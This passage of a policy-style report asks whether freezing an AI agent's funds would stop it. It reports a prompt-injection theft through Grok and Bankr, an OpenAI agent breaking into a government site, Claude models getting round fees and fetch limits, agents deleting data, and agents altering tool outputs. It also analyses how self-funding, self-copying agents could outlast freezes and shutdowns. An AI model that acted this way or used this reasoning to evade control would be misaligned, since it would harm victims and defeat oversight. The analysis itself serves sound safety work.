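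### What an agent can buy directly

Most economic activity still runs through regulated firms, as Denton says in reply to the problem of unfreezable coins. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that cryptocurrency "lacks significant traction in the payments sector", though they see promise in payments by agents. But an agent can keep running with only a small part of the economy, because it needs just a computer and a model.

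The largest cloud companies generally bill customers by card or bank transfer. Some smaller hosting companies accept bitcoin, and on marketplaces such as Akash, people rent out computing power for cryptocurrency. Some resellers of AI model access also take cryptocurrency. An agent may not need to buy model access, because it could run a freely available model on a rented machine.

Many sellers that accept bitcoin use a payment processor that takes the coins, checks the sender's address against lists of suspicious ones, and pays the seller in dollars. In that case Denton is right even about a bitcoin payment, since the processor is a regulated company that can refuse it. The seller could still accept the payment another way, but it would have to handle the coins itself.

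The market built specifically for agents is small. Ling and colleagues checked the main catalogue of services that sell through x402. Its 25,163 listings on Base used 811 payment addresses, because two companies had generated more than three-quarters of the listings from templates. Only 624 of these addresses had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned $10 or more. The catalogue's listings came from 910 websites. The researchers tested one listing from each, and about half responded with a request for payment. Some of the others may have been working at another time, since this was a single quick test.

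What agents can buy has also changed from month to month. Hodge sorted identifiable sellers on Base into AI and agent services, financial services, data, and newly created tokens. In late 2025, most of the money went to speculation, much of it apparently in joke tokens. By mid-2026, AI services again made up a larger share, and payments for them went through a company that routes agents' requests to other sellers. This is convenient for agents, but it adds one more company that could refuse to serve them.

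Nearly all these sellers want USDC. In more than a year of x402 payments that Hodge examined, all other assets together made up only about $210,000. An agent with only bitcoin could buy almost nothing from these sellers directly. It could exchange some of its savings for USDC whenever it had a bill to pay, and Circle could then freeze only the amount waiting to be spent. Circle therefore has less control over an agent's savings than USDC's share of payments suggests.

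Direct bitcoin payments may become easier. Dune reports that the payments company Lightspark extended MPP, the payment standard from Stripe and Tempo, to Lightning, a network for small, fast bitcoin payments. MPP's directory opened with more than 100 services, including Dune, which sells data to agents that have no account with it. Services in the directory don't necessarily take bitcoin, and there is no good count of those that do.

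These figures all leave out hosting companies that accept bitcoin through an ordinary checkout, so they understate what an agent could buy. Even so, Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) estimates that agents spent only about the price of a used car in August 2026.

Denton's claim therefore holds for an agent that wants to act on a large scale. Renting thousands of powerful machines, hiring a workforce or buying equipment would almost certainly involve companies that use banks and check their customers. The claim is much weaker for an agent that needs only one modest server, because it has to find only one seller willing to take its coins.

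### Which money language models choose

Agents can use unfreezable coins, but they may not choose to. *AI Models Overwhelmingly Prefer Bitcoin and Digital-Native Money Over Traditional Fiat* (2026), by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a US think tank, describes an experiment in which language models favoured stablecoins for payments and bitcoin for savings. Across all the answers, they chose bitcoin in 48.3% and stablecoins in 33.2%.

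The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?* reports that bitcoin was the top choice of 22 of the 36 models. Models from different companies gave very different answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose bitcoin 91.3% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose it 18.3% of the time.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology* gives reasons to doubt the institute's claim that its questions were neutral. The instructions told each model that it was an independent agent with no loyalty to any currency or financial institution, and listed "censorship resistance" among the properties to consider. One question asked how to store money while depending as little as possible on any single institution, which comes close to describing bitcoin. The scoring also tilted the comparison with ordinary money, because the institute counted a choice of gold or bonds as a choice of digital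 tokens, reasoning that an AI can't hold physical assets.

The 9,072 answers cover only 1,008 distinct pairs of model and question, because each model answered the same 28 questions nine times with different settings. The institute acknowledges that the instructions may have influenced the results and that the answers don't predict what people or agents will use.

The institute campaigns for policies that favour bitcoin. It says it does not take direction from industry, but Citation Needed, a project that tracks the cryptocurrency industry's political influence, lists the institute's funding as undisclosed. One known donor is Hoseki, a bitcoin company that gave $25,000 for research on transparency and reserves, according to No BS Bitcoin's *Hoseki Announces $25K Donation to Bitcoin Policy Institute*. Nothing connects that donation to the study of AI models.

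*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026), a study without outside funding, tested how much the wording mattered. Nine models ranked eight assets for different purposes. The table shows bitcoin's average rank, where 1 is best.

| What the models were ranking for | Bitcoin's average rank out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Reserve asset | 6.1 |
| Reliable money | 5.0 |
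| Means of payment | 3.6 |
| Crisis or capital controls | 1.5 |
| Use by an autonomous agent | 1.2 |

The models that rated bitcoin as mediocre money always ranked it among the top three assets for an autonomous agent. When Wu swapped the descriptions of bitcoin and US Treasury bills but kept their names, bitcoin rose by up to two places. Removing the names made little difference. The models seem to match an asset's properties to the situation rather than favour bitcoin in general.

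This slightly weakens the case for freezes as an off switch, because an agent that believed it was on its own, or expected someone to block its money, would be in the situation where models rate bitcoin highest. But none of Wu's eight assets was a stablecoin, so the rankings don't show whether such an agent would choose bitcoin over USDC.

A model's preference may also be adjustable. In a separate test, Wu changed the internal activity of one open model, Gemma 3 27B, as the model divided imaginary investors' savings. Strengthening a pattern linked to bitcoin raised bitcoin's average share from 8.5% to 13.7%, and suppressing it lowered the share to 3.9%. Developers could conceivably use this method to make agents less inclined to hold coins that no company can freeze, but it has worked only within limits and on one family of models.

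Both studies asked models what they would do with imaginary money. In real payments, sellers ask for USDC and developers build wallets that hold it, so the agent usually doesn't choose the currency. A preference for bitcoin would make a difference to a freeze only if the agent stopped using its default wallet.

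## Whether an agent stops when its money does

Even if a freeze caught every dollar an agent had, the agent would stop only if it couldn't continue without the money. This is the last of the six conditions for a freeze to work, and whether it is met depends on how the agent does harm. Sometimes the payment itself is the harm. An agent might also spend money to keep itself running while it does other harm. But several of the best-known incidents of 2026 didn't involve money.

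### When the payment is the harm

In February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde made a mistaken transfer worth $450,000. Its maker, the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, explains the error in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a social media account and a wallet containing $50,000. A stranger created a joke token in the agent's name and sent the agent 5% of the supply. After a crash, Pash had to restart the agent, which reread its old conversations but missed that it owned these tokens. When someone online asked for 4 SOL (the Solana blockchain's currency), worth about $320, the agent bought roughly $320 of the joke token. It then checked its balance, treated all 52 million tokens there as part of the purchase, and sent them all.

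The recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026). Quickly freezing the recipient's address could in theory have saved the rest, but joke tokens usually have no issuer that can block an address. Freezing the agent's own wallet afterwards would have achieved nothing. A limit of $1,000 per payment would have prevented the mistake.

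An attacker caused the other loss, in May 2026. Bankr, a trading service that takes instructions over the social network X, had automatically created a wallet for Grok, the chatbot made by xAI. The attacker asked Grok to translate a message in Morse code and pass it on to Bankr's agent. The message was an instruction to send the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, and Bankr's agent obeyed. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The attacker sold them soon afterwards, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, so a freeze would have had very little time to work.

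BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker returned about 80% of the money. A group from the token's community says he offered to return it only after they had identified him. Bankr says it doesn't hold the wallet's keys, but it signed and sent the transfer, so it could have refused. To prevent this kind of attack, an earlier version of its agent ignored messages from Grok. Bankr dropped that safeguard when it rewrote the software and has since restored it.

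A freeze would be more useful against an agent that kept making bad payments, because it would save whatever money the agent had left. Only a control that declines a payment in advance is fast enough to stop a single large mistake.

### When money plays no part

On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body, then found a way into the Medicare site. It read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *OpenAI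 Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister criticised OpenAI's response.

A payment freeze couldn't have stopped the agent, because it didn't need to buy anything and OpenAI was already paying for its computing. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, and the company emailed the Australian government on September 10. If the company running an agent takes almost two months to find a break-in, a bank that sees only payments has no realistic chance of finding it.

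Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on what the model could fetch

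Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. A freeze would not have affected the form, the flaw or the links. The restricted data case, however, shows that a model may find a way around a fee without paying it, so taking away an agent's money could lead it to break rules it would otherwise have paid to follow. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That would prevent all four behaviours in those tests.

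Agents have also done harm by deleting data. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, mention a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database and another agent that deleted a Meta employee's emails. They propose a different way to use money, in which the company that provides an agent would deposit funds in a smart contract and promise that the agent won't break certain rules, such as deleting data without permission. If a user reports a violation and a verifier confirms it, the contract pays the user.

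A system tested on three benchmarks detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, or 79.8% when the agents kept better-structured records. The approach compensates the victim, which gives companies a reason to prevent harm even when the agent never spends anything. But it doesn't stop the agent, and it can't work for an agent with no company behind it.

### Self-sovereign agents

A freeze has the best chance of stopping an agent that pays for its own computing. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that could earn money, rent servers and copy themselves without human involvement. They define a self-sovereign agent as one that acts without supervision, gets and spends its own resources, can move or copy itself between computers, and can adapt when conditions change. They expect agents to become self-sovereign in four stages. The last column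 of the table adds what a freeze would do at each stage.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it | What a freeze would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing that a person provides | Shut down the program or revoke its credentials | Little that the operator couldn't do faster |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut down the server it runs on | Stop it from paying its next bill |
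| 3. Self-copying | Start new copies on other servers | Shut down copies faster than new ones start | Slow the copying, and cut off every copy that shares a blocked wallet |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Change its own methods and code when something stops working | Very difficult for any single company or government | The same as at level 3, until the agent finds another currency, seller or source of income |

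An agent reaches level 2 when it breaks even:

expected revenue ≥ cost of model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent that earns more than it spends can keep running after losing all its savings, as long as new income reaches an address that no one has blocked. A single freeze would therefore work best against an agent that relies on its savings. To stop a profitable agent, issuers would have to keep freezing its new addresses, or its customers would have to stop paying it.

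At level 3, the condition is about speed:

rate at which new copies start > rate at which people shut copies down

In an invented example, an agent has $150 a day to spend on new copies, and each costs $50 to start, so it starts three a day. Hosting companies shut down two a day, so the number of copies grows by one a day. If freezes then block 60% of the daily budget, the agent can start only 1.2 copies a day. The number now falls by 0.8 a day, and a group of 20 copies is gone in 25 days. If the hosting companies weren't shutting down any copies, the same freezes would only slow the growth.

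A freeze adds most at Level 3, because shutting down one server no longer stops the agent and every new rented server costs money. How much it adds depends on how the copies keep their money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. If all the copies share one wallet, blocking it cuts them all off. If each copy has its own wallet, someone has to find every one. In a mixed arrangement, each copy keeps enough for its own costs and sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with the developer. Freezing the shared wallet would then cost the developer money but leave the copies running.

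They expect the shared and mixed arrangements to appear first, because developers profit from them. The first self-funding agents may therefore be easier to freeze than later ones, at least if they share a single wallet.

Rules could also limit copying in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering every copy the moment an agent creates it and capping what the original agent can spend on its copies. Like Denton's wallet register, these rules would restrain only agents inside the system.

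### How long the remaining money lasts

All the numbers in the next example are invented, except that the running cost is realistic. An agent holds $3,000, has no income and spends $24 a day. That is $1 an hour, about the operating cost that the AI company MiniMax has reported for one of its models, according to Qu and colleagues. A freeze catches 60% of the money and leaves $1,200. The time the agent has left is

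days left = money left ÷ (daily cost − daily income) + days already paid for.

| Situation | Days left |
|---|---|
| No freeze | 125 |
| Freeze catches 60% | 50 |
| Freeze catches 60%, and ten copies share the rest | 5 |
| Freeze catches 60%, and the agent earns $12 a day | 100 |
| Freeze catches 60%, and the agent earns $20 a day | 300 |
| Freeze catches 60%, and the agent earns $24 a day or more | No limit |
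| Freeze catches 60%, and the agent has prepaid for 30 days of computing | 80 |
| Freeze catches everything, and the agent has prepaid for 30 days of computing | 30 |

Fifty days is plenty of time to carry out a cyberattack. To stop the single agent within a week, the freeze would have to block about 94% of its money. Blocking 60% is enough to stop ten copies in that time, because they spend the rest ten times as fast. Copying makes an agent harder to shut down but also more expensive to run, so a partial freeze can work better against many copies than against a single agent.

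Income matters even more than the size of the freeze. Earning $20 a day extends the agent's time from 50 days to 300, and earning $24 a day removes the limit. The agent could also make $1,200 last 200 days with no income by running only six hours a day, if its costs fell in proportion, though it would presumably do less harm in that time.

An agent that has prepaid for computing can keep running even after a freeze that blocks all its payments. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that $20-a-month Claude subscriptions effectively covered heavy use by agents, some running around the clock, until Anthropic pushed such use towards metered billing. An agent whose payments were frozen the day after its subscription renewed would still have had almost a month of model use. Metered billing shortens this to whatever use the agent has already paid for, which may last a few hours.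 A server billed at the end of the month causes a similar delay, because it keeps running until the hosting company suspends it for non-payment.

### Whether agents can earn a living

The evidence that agents can support themselves is thin and is going out of date quickly. In 2025, the Remote Labor Index tested agents on real freelance projects, such as game development and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for Manus, one of the best agents at the time. Models have since improved so much that this score is mainly of historical interest. An agent could also fail most of these projects and still support itself, because it can break even by doing one narrow kind of work well.

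Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about $29 a day, slightly more than the $24 running cost in the example. But the source is a post by the agent's developer, the figure is revenue rather than profit, and one week is weak evidence that the income would continue.

The largest sums have come from joke tokens. Lobstar Wilde's wallet received a fee each time someone traded the token in its name, and the agent's mistake drew so much attention that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of that day. Marino and Juels describe another agent, Terminal of Truths, which promoted a token it had received until its holding was worth more than $1 million. Humans made both agents, and both depended on speculators who found them entertaining. An agent in hiding could hardly attract that kind of attention. Qu and colleagues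 point out that most agents of this type rely on a single source of income, which a platform could end by changing its policies.

Crime may be a more likely source of income for an agent that no one controls. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue might find that illegal work, such as phishing, pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. A freeze would then be easier to obtain than if the agent had earned its money legally.

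No benchmark yet measures both what agents earn and what they spend, so it isn't clear how many could break even. Qu and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that fully self-sovereign agents didn't exist yet, mainly because agents working over long periods lose track of their goals or build on their own mistakes. They also noted that running costs were falling rapidly. Cheaper computing makes it easier for an agent to break even and makes any unfrozen savings last longer.

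### Whether agents can copy themselves

Two studies from 2025 reached opposite conclusions about whether AI models can copy themselves. Pan and colleagues found that models could create a working copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues' RepliBench tests found that models couldn't yet spread to outside computers on their own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, calls the evidence speculative and conflicting. It notes that neither study showed an agent copying itself over a sustained period while finding resources and avoiding detection. But its conclusion rests on those two studies, and the models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

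A newer study, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), reports that models can break into computers and copy themselves without human help, and warns that there would be no single off switch once this happened outside a test. It also cites an estimate by the research organisation METR that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. Agents may therefore now be able to do things they could not do in 2025.

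An agent that copies itself onto computers it has broken into doesn't pay rent, so freezing its money wouldn't affect how fast those copies spread. The agent also wouldn't need to pass the identity checks that stopped the models in RepliBench. But a stolen computer's owner can find and remove the copy at any time, and most computers lack the powerful hardware a capable model needs. An agent might use rented machines when it has money and stolen ones when it doesn't. A freeze would then push it onto stolen machines, which are less reliable, and this would hinder the agent but also create new victims.

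### A wallet doesn't make an agent independent

Allen and colleagues warn that instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to acquire resources and protect themselves, makes "unstoppable autonomous agents" more dangerous. An agent wouldn't have to be malicious to resist a freeze, because almost any goal is easier to reach with money.

The same survey argues that a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, contrary to a popular claim. It distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns rather than following fixed rules, and execution autonomy if other people can't tamper with it or shut it down. Many current agents have only the first kind, and a wallet provides neither. It only lets the agent pay without waiting for a person's approval, so the operator can still turn off the servers.

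The argument works against freezes too. If a wallet doesn't keep an agent running, then blocking the wallet doesn't necessarily stop it.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain that comes closer to depending on its wallet. In August 2026, its developer permanently gave up the power to change the programs that govern it, and those programs stop the agent automatically if its wallet runs out of money. But the agent also stops if Solana stops, or if the operator turns off a computer that produces the proofs the agent needs or withholds a signing key. The operator, who also pays the network fees, could therefore stop the agent without touching its money.

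A freeze might not trigger the automatic stop either, because frozen money stays in the wallet and a program that checks only the balance would still count it. Anyone designing an agent to stop when it runs out of usable money would need to make it check whether it can still pay.

Qu and colleagues take independence more seriously, arguing that controls by cloud companies, platforms and governments would make self-sovereign agents rarer but wouldn't rule them out. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since Allen and colleagues describe what a wallet does by itself, while Qu and colleagues describe a wallet combined with an income and the ability to copy. A freeze affects only the wallet, so it works best where the agent has no other way to get computing.

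### Comparing a freeze with other ways to stop an agent

The people running an agent usually have faster options than freezing its money, such as revoking its access or shutting down its server. The times for those two options in this table are rough estimates.

| Method | How soon it takes effect | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking an action | Before the action runs | Agents whose developer monitors them | Agents running outside the developer's systems |
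| Revoking model access | Seconds to minutes after the decision | Every copy that uses the same account | Agents that run a freely available model themselves |
| Shutting down the server | Minutes, if the hosting company agrees | Everything on that server | Copies on other servers |
| Freezing the money | About an hour at best and often days, plus the time until the remaining money and prepaid computing run out | Every copy that pays from a blocked account or address, wherever it runs | Unfreezable coins, stolen computing, and harm that costs nothing |

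Blocking the action is best when possible. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes software that checks, while a model is working, whether it is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, the software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This doesn't require a bank or a stablecoin issuer, and the agent has no time to react.

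Revoking model access works almost as well against an agent that depends on a company's model, because the agent can't plan anything without it. But it doesn't affect an agent that runs a freely available model on its own server, and the model's developer may have trouble singling out an agent that buys access through a reseller.

A freeze helps most when investigators know where an agent's money is but not where the agent is. For example, a victim may have the address that received a payment but not know which server the agent runs on. A freeze can also help when the hosting company is in a country that won't cooperate, because a stablecoin issuer can block the agent's address without the host's agreement. If copies of the agent are running on dozens of servers but share one wallet, blocking the wallet may be quicker than contacting every hosting company.

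Payment records are also harder to falsify. An agent that tampers with its own logs could mislead the people monitoring it, but it can't edit a bank's records or a blockchain's. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It found that agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

An agent's payment records can show investigators which companies it rents servers from, which is a reason to delay a freeze. Once the agent can't pay, there are no new payments to trace. If it isn't doing urgent harm, investigators may do better to follow its payments for a few days, find its servers, and then shut them down at the same time as they freeze the money. If it is about to do something dangerous, waiting for a complete list of servers would be a mistake.
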